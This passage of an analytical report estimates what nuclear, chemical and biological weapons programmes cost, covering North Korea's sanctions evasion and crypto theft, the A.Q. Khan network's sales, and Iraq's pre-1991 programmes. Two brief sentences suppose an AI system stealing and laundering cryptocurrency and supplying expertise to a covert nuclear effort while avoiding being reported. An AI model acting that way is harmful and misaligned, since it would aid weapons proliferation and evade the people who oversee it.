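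Operating costs also include fuel, repairs and many less specialised workers, so this does not prove the figure wrong. But if the expert priced labour and land at close to South Korean rates, he overstated what North Korea paid. His assumption about easy purchases would have led him to understate it, and nobody outside the country can say which error is larger.

A government can order its own engineers to work for almost nothing, but it has to pay foreign suppliers in foreign currency. Sanctions make that currency harder to earn, and the trade they prevent is a cost that doesn't appear in any weapons budget. Snyder, in *The Economic Costs of North Korean Nuclear Development*, projected that keeping the weapons would cost North Korea over $100 billion in trade by 2020. Its total trade in 2012 was under $10 billion. His figure is for lost trade rather than lost income. It also assumes that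 a disarmed North Korea would have opened up its economy, so not all of the loss can be attributed to the weapons.

### Earning foreign money under sanctions

A panel of UN experts used to monitor the sanctions, but it has disbanded. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, now do similar work as the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Much of their evidence comes from their own intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. North Korea called the team a "ghost group" in September 2026 (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

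MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that cryptocurrency theft brought in about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024. Since the thefts came to at least $1.19 billion, total earnings must have been roughly $3.6 billion. The team thinks North Korea probably earned more that year than it had before the UN tightened sanctions in 2016 and 2017. (Prices have changed so little since 2024 that converting these recent sums would barely alter them.)

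North Korea has earned an estimated $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, according to Lee Yeon-woo (2026) in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*. That averages more than $4 billion a year, which exceeds the total implied by the monitors' figures for 2024. Either Russian payments rose steeply after 2024 or the $22 billion includes goods and technology as well as money.

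Ordinary trade has also recovered. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports a human rights group's findings that forced labour sustains banned coal and mineral exports, which move through a shipping network in China and Russia.

Workers abroad earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025, according to MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). The team estimates that there are between 35,600 and 101,280 of these workers in at least 17 countries, mostly in China and Russia, although UN members were supposed to send all North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. The state takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages.

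North Korean programmers who take remote jobs under false identities earn far more than labourers. MSMT estimates that these programmers brought in $350 million to $800 million in 2024. Some of them live abroad, so adding this estimate to the one for overseas workers would probably count some people twice.

Cryptocurrency theft has grown fastest. North Korean hackers took more than $2 billion in 2025, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published by TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, puts the total for 2026 at $7.4 billion by 30 October. Most of that came from a single theft on 29 October, when hackers moved about $6.36 billion out of the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. Without that theft, the 2026 total would have been lower than the total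 for 2025. The amount taken from Binance is about half of everything TRM Labs believes North Korea has stolen since 2017, and over a fifth of the country's yearly output.

The FBI and two tracing firms attribute the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking unit. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) bases this attribution on how the funds moved in the first hours. President Trump said two days after the theft that the government did not yet know whether North Korea was responsible.

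### How much stolen cryptocurrency becomes usable money?

The headline figures are what the coins were worth when they were stolen. To spend the money, the hackers usually have to exchange the coins for types that no company can freeze, hide where they came from, and sell them for ordinary currency to brokers, most of them in China, who take a cut. Fees, price changes and police action reduce the total further.

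North Korea's success at cashing out stolen cryptocurrency has varied widely. In February 2025 it stole nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and MSMT believes it had probably cashed out all of it by September. In 2024, North Korean programmers stole $62.5 million from an online game called Munchables, but they had planned the theft much better than the laundering. They cashed out only $6,220 and returned the coins the next day.

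The Binance theft was too large to hide quickly. Much of the haul was in stablecoins, whose value is tied to the dollar and whose issuers can freeze them. The freezes began less than an hour after the first transfers. Chainalysis found that the hackers rushed to swap $325 million of stablecoins for another currency and received $285 million, a loss of 12 percent.

| Binance theft, as of 30 October 2026 | Amount |
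|---|---|
| Stolen | $6.36 billion |
| Frozen | Nearly $2.7 billion |
| Held by the hackers in assets that no issuer can freeze | $2.4 billion |
| In neither category | About $1.3 billion |

If converting the $2.4 billion into cash cost another 12 percent, North Korea would keep about $2.1 billion. At the pace of the Bybit laundering, the conversion would take nearly a year. Both figures are illustrative, since brokers may charge more for such notorious coins or be unable to handle so many. An analyst quoted by Lee Yeon-woo expected North Korea to keep billions even if Binance eventually recovered half.

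North Korea can sometimes do without brokers. MSMT found that the country's officials had used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and copper. An AI system that stole cryptocurrency would face the same freezes and would need brokers whenever a seller wanted ordinary money.

### What ties the money to weapons?

The best evidence is that nearly all the hackers and programmers MSMT identified work for organisations that the UN has sanctioned for their part in the weapons programs. The Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry, which manages the nuclear program day to day, runs its own teams of programmers in China. Programmers generally have to give half their income to the organisation that employs them. These organisations spend at least part of it on their own activities, which include weapons but also building projects and consumer goods.

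Some evidence from individual accounts and deals also connects cryptocurrency to the arms trade. A representative of a North Korean arms-trading company controlled accounts in Cambodia that held part of the proceeds of a $600 million theft in 2022. Another official arranged to sell portable anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in stablecoins. But these cases involve conventional weapons, and some of the deals were only planned.

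No public evidence traces stolen cryptocurrency to a nuclear plant, and the government has many other uses for foreign money. UPI reported a South Korean lawmaker's claim that North Korea had imported $2.09 billion of luxury goods (about $2.8 billion in 2025 dollars) despite a ban. Stolen money that pays for something else still frees other funds for weapons, as with foreign aid to Pakistan.

Cryptocurrency theft cannot have paid for North Korea's first bombs, because the country tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and began stealing cryptocurrency only around 2017. But the amount it stole in 2025 was about three times ICAN's estimate of $656 million for its nuclear spending that year. The thefts could therefore have covered all of that year's spending even if more than half the money had been lost or spent elsewhere.

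### Fifty warheads or 150?

Estimates of the arsenal that North Korea's spending has produced differ by a factor of three. The US Congressional Research Service puts it at around 50 warheads, and ICAN cites 60. In November 2025 a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses estimated 127 to 150 (Jung, 2025, *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*). He based his estimate on known production rates for fissile material and the recent expansion of the plants. This method estimates how many warheads the material would allow, and North Korea may not have assembled them all.

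The table gives rough costs per warhead. In 2012 the anonymous expert thought North Korea had enough plutonium for at least six bombs, and unconfirmed reports suggested it had enough enriched uranium for three to six more. The last row assumes that North Korea spent ICAN's 2025 figure every year from 2013 to 2025.

| Spending counted | Total, 2025 dollars | Warheads | Cost per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
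| Expert's total, to 2012 | $9.2 billion | 6 to 12 | $770 million to $1.5 billion |
| Officials' total, to 2013 | $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion | 6 to 12 | $125 million to $350 million |
| ICAN's yearly figure, 2013 to 2025 | $8.5 billion | 40 to 140 more | $60 million to $210 million |

The last row, unlike the others, apparently includes missiles, so the cost may have fallen more since 2012 than it appears. One would expect the cost to fall once the plants and staff exist. Even the lowest figure is about five times the average of roughly $12 million for the far larger American arsenal.

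If the higher count is right, North Korea either builds warheads fairly cheaply or spends more than ICAN estimates. ICAN's estimate does not depend on the size of the arsenal, so it cannot be used to tell which is true.

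## What did nuclear technology cost on A.Q. Khan's black market?

From the late 1980s until 2003, A.Q. Khan and his partners sold other governments the enrichment technology that Pakistan had spent years acquiring. The known payments are a few million dollars from Iran and at least $100 million from Libya, and neither country received a working plant. These sums are tiny compared with what nuclear-armed states spent on their own programs.

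### How a buying network began to sell

Khan built his network in the 1970s to buy equipment for Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) traces it to his early years in Europe, where he learned which companies could supply an enrichment program.

One of the fullest accounts of the later sales is *Nuclear Black Markets*, a 2007 dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (Tahir, 2009) reproduces the relevant chapter. By the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory was moving to a better centrifuge and had a surplus of the old ones. He was also ordering more parts than Pakistan needed, and only the president had the authority to question his shipments. Many of his suppliers stayed with him because exports paid them far more than Pakistan had.

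The prices were low partly because Pakistan had already paid for the research, the failed attempts and some of the machines. The network could therefore profit while charging little more than the cost of supplying another customer.

Iran first bought from the network in 1987. Libya first bought between 1989 and 1991, then returned in the mid-1990s and became the biggest customer. Iraq received an offer in 1990, and North Korea obtained centrifuges in the late 1990s. The network also offered help to Egypt, which is believed to have refused, and to Syria, which apparently received nothing, according to *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005). David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, has written much of the public history of the network.

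### What the network asked and what buyers paid

| Buyer | Sum | Asked, agreed or paid? | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1987 | $3 million | Reportedly agreed | $8.5 million |
| Libya, 1989–91 | Not published | Paid | Unknown |
| Iraq, 1990 | $5 million, plus 10% of all purchases | Asked | $12 million, plus 10% |
| Iraq, 1990 | About $150 million | Seller's estimate of the whole cost | $370 million |
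| Iran, 1993–94 | About $3 million | Paid, perhaps as a first instalment | $6.5 million |
| Libya, 1997–2003 | At least $100 million | Paid, according to the US government | $175 million to $200 million |

In 1987 the network gave Iran a one-page handwritten list of items for sale, reportedly priced from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars. Iran bought only a small part of what was offered. It later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that it had received drawings and some parts of two dismantled centrifuges.

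Khan's main middleman, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, told Malaysian police about the second Iranian payment. He said an Iranian had brought about $3 million in cash in two briefcases to pay for two containers of used centrifuges, according to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). The IISS dossier calls the $3 million an initial payment and says the total is unknown. Accounts of both Iranian deals give the same sum, so someone may have attached one payment to two different dates.

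General Mirza Aslam Beg, a former Pakistani army chief, was quoted as saying that Iran had proposed a $4 billion (about $10 billion in 2025 dollars) deal for nuclear technology around 1989 and would have paid $6 billion or more (about $16 billion or more in 2025 dollars). The dossier calls these sums exaggerated because they are far above the prices in Khan's actual deals.

The offer to Iraq came in October 1990, when the country was under embargo for invading Kuwait. UN inspectors found documents describing it in 1995. Albright and Hinderstein (2004), in *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990*, describe a price of $5 million up front plus a 10 percent commission on everything Iraq bought through the network, so the advance did not cover the equipment.

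Another document put the total at $150 million. According to The Day's *Saddam weighed nuclear 'package' deal* (2010), a Washington Post story about Albright's book *Peddling Peril*, the seller said Pakistan had needed ten years and $300 million to get the bomb, but Iraq could do it in about three years for half as much. The package included designs, production plants and foreign experts. If the $150 million included the advance and the commission, the network would have kept about $18 million and spent the other $132 million on goods and services.

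The $300 million that Pakistan supposedly spent is about a tenth of what a Pakistani official said the weapons and missiles had cost. It is much closer to the budget Khan later claimed for his laboratory, which would total $200 million to $250 million over ten years. The figure in the sales pitch probably covered the laboratory and little else, and the pitch's estimate for Iraq may have left out just as much.

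Iraq had no good way to check what it was buying. The intermediary claimed to work for a company owned by Khan's brother, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Project AB*. In the memos translated in the Wilson Center's *Correspondence between the MIC and the Petro Chemical Group* (1990), Iraqi officials worried about entrapment and said they had ignored similar proposals. They asked for a sample of the design and later told inspectors that none had arrived. War began three months after the offer. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer, but IAEA officials were convinced it was genuine.

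### Where Libya's money went

Nobody has published a full account of the Libyan deal. Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the agency's main report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), does not give a total. The figure of at least $100 million comes from the US government. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, asked the dossier's editor, Mark Fitzpatrick, how much Khan had made from his private business. Fitzpatrick said he knew only of the $100 million from Libya, and did not know what had happened to it.

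Police and court records show where some of the money went. A Malaysian factory made parts under a contract worth about $3.5 million (about $6 million in 2025 dollars), and its managers apparently believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Albright and Hinderstein say the factory supplied 15 percent of the parts meant for Libya. It received only about 3.5 percent of the $100 million, which suggests that ordinary machining was a small part of the price.

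A larger share went on equipment built in South Africa, which the IISS dossier values at $33 million. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, later stood trial for his part in that work. DW's *German Trial Could Shed Light on Global Nuclear Nexus* reports the prosecutors' original claim that he had received 55 million marks, or $34 million, of which 25 million marks was profit. The two totals are close, so they may refer to the same contract. In that case, this one system accounted for about a third of Libya's known spending, and profit made up 45 percent of its price, far above the 10 percent commission in the Iraqi offer.

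In 2008 Lerch pleaded guilty and agreed to pay 3.5 million euros, an eighth of the amount in the original charge. The U.S. Consulate Frankfurt's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008) says this was the court's estimate of what he had earned from the network. Prosecutors made the deal because several governments, including South Africa's, had not given them the evidence they wanted, so the estimate could be low. Minty told the IAEA's board in *A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation network* (2007) that a South African court had confiscated 2.8 million euros and 6 million rand from Lerch's associate Gerhard Wisser. The money came from work for both Libya and Pakistan.

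Libya's payment was supposed to buy a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges, a workshop for making parts, training abroad and continuing technical help. Libya also received documents describing a nuclear weapon. It said these were a bonus, but the dossier mentions a price of $20 million to $50 million. The deal did not include fissile material, and Libya would have had to supply its own engineers to run the plant for years.

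### What Libya had in 2003

Khan had already offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libya turned him down because a senior official decided that the project would demand too much of the country's science and industry. Libya bought technical information from him between 1989 and 1991, but later told the IAEA that it had not been worth the price.

The large order went little better. Libya got one centrifuge to work in October 2000. It began installing groups of centrifuges but had completed none by April 2002, when it packed up and moved the equipment for security reasons. Large shipments for the new plant started to arrive that December without some essential parts, which the network had trouble making. According to the Royal Malaysia Police, Libya had also paid for at least one item that its supplier never managed to obtain.

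In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship that was carrying parts to Libya, and in December Libya gave up the program. Inspectors found much of the equipment still in unopened boxes. Libya had enriched no uranium, and the IAEA concluded that the country could not have designed or made the parts of a weapon.

It is less clear what would have happened if the deal had continued. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled the plant in another four or five years, more than a decade after the 1997 deal. Khan's agent had promised Iraq three years. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004) stresses instead how much progress Libya made under sanctions and inspections. Libya had made progress in buying equipment but very little in using it.

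### Iran's twenty years

Iran needed about twenty years to turn its first purchase into an enrichment plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007) describes the work from the 1987 deal onward. By Iran's account, only three researchers worked on centrifuges for the first six years.

The second purchase brought more equipment, much of it apparently from an order Libya had placed. The parts were so poor that in 1996 the network gave Iran drawings of a more advanced centrifuge as compensation. Iran did not start work on that model until 2002, because its managers thought they could not yet master the manufacturing. Iran met the network's representatives 13 times between 1994 and 1999, and successfully tested the older model only at the end of the decade.

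By November 2007 Iran was running nearly 3,000 centrifuges, which enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors. The few million dollars it is known to have paid Khan does not include the cost of most of what it needed, which it made or bought itself.

Twenty years overstates how long a determined buyer would have needed, since Iran assigned so few people to the project at first. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network. The information let Iran skip some of the research, as espionage had for the Soviets, but Iranians still had to learn how to make the machines work.

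### Could a buyer purchase a bomb?

The network's discovery raised fears that any state or terrorist group with enough money could buy nuclear weapons technology off the shelf, according to the Rising Powers Initiative, a research project on foreign policy. By 2003 the network was offering nearly everything except the fissile material. The IAEA was disturbed to find that much of the network's information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form and so easy to copy.

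IAEA spokeswoman Melissa Fleming told RFE/RL that terrorists would be unlikely to want centrifuge technology, because using it would take a state apparatus, major industry and many scientists. She was more worried about a group that had weapon blueprints and could get fissile material elsewhere. No known Khan deal included weapons-grade material.

The record mostly supports Fleming. The large Libyan order is imperfect evidence because foreign governments intervened before Libya could finish the plant, but the years before it are better evidence. From the early 1980s until 1992, Libya had oil money and a foreign centrifuge expert's help, and still could not produce a working centrifuge. The IISS dossier makes a similar point about the weapon documents, which were incomplete. Libya probably lacked the specialists to fill the gaps, while Iran, Iraq and North Korea probably had them.

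A private buyer would also have had to trust the sellers. According to Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, US intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000, and in 2003 three of its Swiss members, Friedrich Tinner and his two sons, were working for the CIA against it. An AI system might supply some of the expertise that Libya lacked, but it would still need somewhere to build a plant, people to run the plant, and suppliers who wouldn't cheat the AI or report it.

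### What did Pakistan's government know?

If Pakistan's leaders approved the sales, the prices partly reflected foreign policy, and the known payments may not be the full price. The government has always said that Khan acted alone. He said the same when he confessed on television in February 2004, but had withdrawn the confession by 2008. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports his claims that the government had been fully aware of his activities and that President Pervez Musharraf had forced him to take the blame.

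Khan had an obvious reason to shift responsibility to the government, and the government had an obvious reason to deny it. Foreign governments and the IAEA could not settle the matter by questioning Khan in person because Pakistan refused them access to him. The IAEA could only send him written questions.

The IISS dossier finds no evidence that anyone gave Khan a clear order to supply Iran, although several senior officials seem to have known about the talks. It argues that Pakistan's government is unlikely to have authorised the Libyan deal, because doing so would have risked the country's new alliance with the United States for only $100 million.

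The case for official involvement is strongest with North Korea, which was supplying Pakistan with missiles at the time. Military aircraft probably carried some of the centrifuge equipment, and no evidence has emerged that North Korea paid Khan for it. Pakistan says it bought the missiles for $210 million in cash (about $430 million in 2025 dollars). But in 1996 its foreign reserves covered only three weeks of imports, and many analysts doubt that it could have paid. They suspect that Pakistan gave North Korea the centrifuges as part of the payment, but nobody has been able to prove it.

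## What did Iraq get for its spending before 1991?

Iraq ran nuclear, chemical and biological programs under one ruler, Saddam Hussein, and paid for them from the same oil income. The nuclear program almost certainly cost the most, and it had produced no weapon when the Gulf War began in January 1991.

| Program | Main period | People | Estimated cost | Result by January 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
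| Nuclear | 1981–91, after a reactor project in the 1970s | About 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers | $5 billion to $10 billion ($12 billion to $24 billion in 2025 dollars) | No weapon |
| Chemical | 1980s, with battlefield use from 1983 to 1988 | No accepted figure | No accepted figure | Used on a large scale |
| Biological | Begun in 1974, with the main military effort from 1985 | No accepted figure | No accepted figure | About 200 bombs and 25 missiles filled, none used |

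### Where the $10 billion comes from

Davis and Kay, who both took part in the UN inspections after the war, wrote in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the equipment and staff Iraq deployed in its nuclear program between 1981 and 1991 might have been worth $5 billion to $10 billion. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, the first estimate was about $5 billion, and later estimates were double that.

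Davis and Kay's wording suggests that they were valuing what inspectors had found, rather than adding up what Iraq had paid. Pricing Iraqi labour and home-made machines at Western rates would inflate such a valuation, as it did in the CIA's Soviet estimates. Their article also appeared three years before inspectors saw the best evidence, more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents that Iraq handed over in 1995 after Hussein Kamel defected. Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had run the weapons programs.

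Scholars later treated the upper end of the range as fact. A few weeks before the 2003 invasion, Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear official who had moved to the United States, said in a CNN interview that an Israeli air raid in 1981 had turned a program of 400 people and $400 million (about $1.4 billion in 2025 dollars) into one of 7,000 people and $10 billion (*National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker*, 2003). The political scientist Dan Reiter repeated these numbers without qualification in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) shows another scholar, Colin Kahl, citing Reiter for them.

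Hamza is a weak source for a budget. Reiter notes that Kamel called him a "professional liar", and that David Albright, who had written an article with him, came to think he exaggerated his experiences in Iraq. Two former senior American officials defended him. His numbers were also inconsistent. History News Network reports that he elsewhere put the staff at 12,000. Reiter's footnote also cites the memoir of Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the program, but does not make clear which figures come from which man. If Jafar also gave the $10 billion figure, it would be much more credible, though he too could have taken it from the inspectors' published range.

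Sources also differ on what the figure covers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, gives $5 billion to $10 billion as the cost of exploring uranium enrichment alone. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, says only that Iraq's enrichment work cost more than $1 billion (more than $2.4 billion in 2025 dollars), based on IAEA reports, Iraqi documents and interviews. This is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the higher figures. But enrichment was the core of the program, so a total of $10 billion would mean that Iraq spent either far more than $1 billion on enrichment or very large sums on everything else.

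Several billion dollars is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost. Ten billion is the top of a rough range, and little evidence supports higher figures.

The head count has similar problems. The figures of 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers come from Kay's testimony to the US Senate in October 1991. Jafar counted about 8,000 people "involved directly or indirectly" by the end of 1990, according to Fox News' *Book Gulf War Stopped Iraq Nukes*. Builders and factory workers may account for the gap, because Iraq used more than 20 factories and other state enterprises for the nuclear work.

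Iraqi memoirs do not settle these questions. Musings on Iraq's *Review Unrevealed Milestones in the Iraqi National Nuclear Program 1981-1991* (2024) describes a book that three of the scientists wrote partly because they thought two colleagues' books were full of misinformation. Imad Khadduri, who edited that book, gives a rare itemised cost in MEMRI's *Iraqi Nuclear Scientist Imad Khadouri Reviews Saddam's Nuclear Program*, where he recalls renting a technical library from an American company for $250,000 a year (roughly $750,000 in 2025 dollars).

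### The cheaper programs

By Saddam's own standard, Iraq's chemical program was worth the money. Iraq used chemical weapons repeatedly against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, killing thousands. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Saddam believed weapons of mass destruction had saved his regime several times.

The chemical program's cost is much harder to establish. The Office of Technology Assessment projected that producing hundreds of tons of agent would cost tens of millions of 1993 dollars. Iraq probably spent more because it was supplying a long war, but it would have had to spend about a hundred times the projected amount to match the nuclear program's cost.

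The cost of the biological program is even harder to estimate because its money and staff came from several parts of the state. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* (1998), it started in 1974 under the ministry of higher education, with funding from the intelligence ministry and its first employees from the defence ministry. It later recruited from universities. Iraq may have suspended the military side between 1979 and 1985 and worked only on weapons for secret operations. Any Iraqi figures would also need checking, because the Washington Institute judged that Iraq's supposedly complete 1997 declaration still withheld and distorted information.

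The filled weapons were probably of little military use. The microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas, in *Iraq's biological weapons. The past as future?* (1997), gives three reasons: the arsenal was small, the munitions spread their contents inefficiently, and the American-led coalition controlled the air and had crippled Iraq's command system. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) agreed about the munitions but thought Iraq had researched the agents adequately.

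### Oil, war and foreign contractors

Oil gave Saddam money and commercial favours to offer. In the mid-1970s Iraq agreed to buy Osirak, a French research reactor. Hamza writes in his memoir, quoted by CNN, that the deal included French access to Iraqi oil, Iraqi imports of French cars, a contract to build a lake resort and promises to buy military aircraft. If so, Iraq gave more for the reactor than its price. Hamza also claims that the French knew what the reactor was for. Reiter doubts that France was so indifferent to its purpose, since France had refused to sell a type of reactor better suited to making plutonium and kept its own technicians on the site.

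The war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, competed with the weapons programs for money but also helped them buy things. It cost Iraq $150 billion (very roughly $460 billion in 2025 dollars), much of it borrowed from Gulf neighbours and the Soviet Union, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *ISG Final Report*. The inspectors' estimate of nuclear spending is 3 to 7 percent of that. The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear* argues that the war and its debts made it impossible for Saddam to concentrate on a bomb. But Khadduri, one of the scientists, said they had "unlimited resources", and in an article quoted by the New Statesman the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer called the secret program well funded. Both accounts could be true if Saddam protected the nuclear budget while the rest of the economy suffered.

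In the late 1980s, Kamel's Ministry of Industry and Military Industrialization used contacts from Iraq's wartime arms buying for nuclear work. German businessmen who were already supplying conventional arms and missile factories introduced Iraqi engineers to German enrichment experts. Albright considers this help the key to Iraq's steady progress with centrifuges between 1988 and 1990. In 1987, a Yugoslav company signed a contract to build the first large enrichment plant. Jafar said Iraq tried to build what it could itself and sometimes imported equipment through its oil or other industries.

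Western governments licensed some of the trade. Between October 1986 and August 1990, the US Commerce Department approved 500 exports to Iraq of goods with both civil and military uses, worth $728 million (about $2 billion in 2025 dollars), according to press summaries on acamedia.info. Iraq did not necessarily buy everything that was approved, and much of the equipment may have had nothing to do with weapons. According to the same summaries, the Defense Department in 1986 blocked delivery of a large computer for a military research project called Saad 16, but the Commerce Department approved it in 1990.

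Iraq did not always need a convincing story to find a seller. Hamza says that in 1987 he led a team that asked a German company for a metals plant and gave a flimsy excuse for wanting it. The Germans laughed, then offered the plant for $120 million (about $340 million in 2025 dollars). A.Q. Khan's offer came too late to make much difference.

### Why the nuclear program delivered least

Iraq failed to build a nuclear weapon partly because nuclear weapons are harder to make than chemical ones. Poor government cannot be the whole explanation, since the same ruler and many of the same ministries managed to supply the army with chemical weapons. But it probably did more damage to the nuclear project, which needed thousands of people to work together for a decade.

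The program also had to start again halfway through. Iraq had hoped to get plutonium from its French reactor, but Israel bombed it in June 1981, just before it was due to begin operating. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021), the raid and the war with Iran ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms and drove the program underground. Saddam, who had imprisoned Jafar in 1979, brought him back after the raid and told him to build a bomb.

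Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed Iraq. Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter discusses, thinks it did, because it forced the Iraqis to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was beyond their abilities. Reiter replies that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and that inspectors would have noticed the attempt. In 1979 Iraqi scientists estimated the reactor's maximum plutonium output at about a quarter of the Israeli figure. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but by a slower and more difficult route. Jafar told inspectors that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the attack. If she and Jafar are right, the raid led to most of the billions Iraq spent.

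Iraq then spread its effort across at least five enrichment methods. A secret reactor meant to replace Osirak never got past theoretical studies, and Iraq had largely set it aside by 1988. Around the same time, managers gave up on the second-choice enrichment method and moved its team to centrifuges, which Iraq had rejected in 1981 as too difficult. *Iraq's shop-till-you-drop nuclear program* compares this use of several methods with the Manhattan Project, but the Americans had the staff and industry to build full-scale plants for several methods. Iraq's first large plant was at least a year behind schedule by August 1990.

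Political pressure mostly encouraged people to hide bad news. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) reports in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, a summary of her book *Unclear Physics*, that in 1985 Iraq's leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date, but nobody dared to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, run by Kamel, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of them.

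Rivalry made things worse. In August 1987 the program's second team, under Mahdi Obeidi, broke away from Jafar. Inspectors attributed the split mainly to a clash of personalities, along with the team's belief that Jafar's preferred method would fail. Hamza says Obeidi had boasted to Kamel of a result he could not produce, then accused Jafar of giving him too little support. Braut-Hegghammer describes scientists spending whole days in meetings, blaming one another for delays. Saddam knew nothing about nuclear science and heard only what they chose to tell him, so he had no good way to judge which of them deserved more money.

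Kamel was brutal and threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but he never did. He helped the program more by ignoring Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. For much of the 1980s, that rule had stopped the program from buying expertise it could have afforded.

### How close was Iraq to a bomb?

Many who have studied the program think Iraq was only a few years from success when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

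| Who | What Iraq would have had | When |
|---|---|---|
| Davis and Kay | Enough enriched uranium for one bomb | In 18 to 30 months |
| Western experts, in 1992 press reports | Enough enriched uranium for one bomb | In two to three years at least |
| Jafar | A weapon | In three years, give or take one |
| Albright, as Reiter cites him | Enough enriched uranium for two bombs | By 1995 |
| Braut-Hegghammer | Nuclear weapons | Mid-1990s |

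The experts' estimate comes from another set of summaries on acamedia.info. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) also judged that Iraq would have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s. These judgements are not fully independent, since most rely on the same inspections and the same few Iraqi witnesses. They also assume that a program that had long missed its deadlines would have started meeting them. Still, foreign help had begun to speed up the work, and nobody has identified an obstacle that would have stopped Iraq permanently. It seems more likely than not that Iraq would have had a bomb by about 1995.

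That would have been about fourteen years after the program began in earnest, which is slow but not hopeless. By the inspectors' estimate, Iraq had already spent more than the $3.2 billion that a Pakistani official gave as the cost of his country's weapons and missiles. So a small budget alone can't explain Iraq's failure to get a bomb, unless the much higher private estimate for Pakistan is correct.

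The second claim, that Iraq was only months from a nuclear weapon, is disputed. In August 1990 its leaders ordered a crash program to build one within six months. They planned to use enriched uranium from imported reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. Kamel told Saddam that autumn that they were on the threshold, which Braut-Hegghammer says was untrue. By January 1991 the work was several months late. Inspectors thought Iraq might have finished a device in the second half of 1991 if it had solved certain technical problems, but that a missile warhead would have taken much longer. Reiter doubts that Iraq could have finished even a device by then, because so many tasks remained.

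After nine years and billions of dollars, Iraq's own plants were still far from producing highly enriched uranium, so the crash program relied on imported fuel. Inspectors later had that fuel removed from Iraq. In a 1998 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA said it had found no sign that Iraq had ever produced nuclear weapons.

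## What did the Soviet and American biological weapons programs cost?

The usual cost figures for the two largest biological weapons programs are $35 billion for the Soviet Union and $700 million for the United States. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) gives both figures and argues that such weapons are slow and expensive to develop and rarely justify the investment. The American figure fits most other evidence about that program, but the Soviet figure is much less reliable and is probably far more than the Soviet government spent.

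| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1928–92, mostly after 1972 | 1943–69 |
| Usual estimate | $35 billion | About $700 million |
| 2025 dollars | $48 billion to $95 billion | $7 billion to $9 billion |
| Staff | 60,000 to 70,000 in the late 1980s | About 4,000 at the end of the Second World War |

The Soviet range is wide because it is unclear which year's dollars the $35 billion figure is in. The lower end assumes 2014 dollars, and the upper end assumes late-1980s dollars. The American range depends on how much of the money the government spent early, when a dollar bought more.

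### Who ran the Soviet program?

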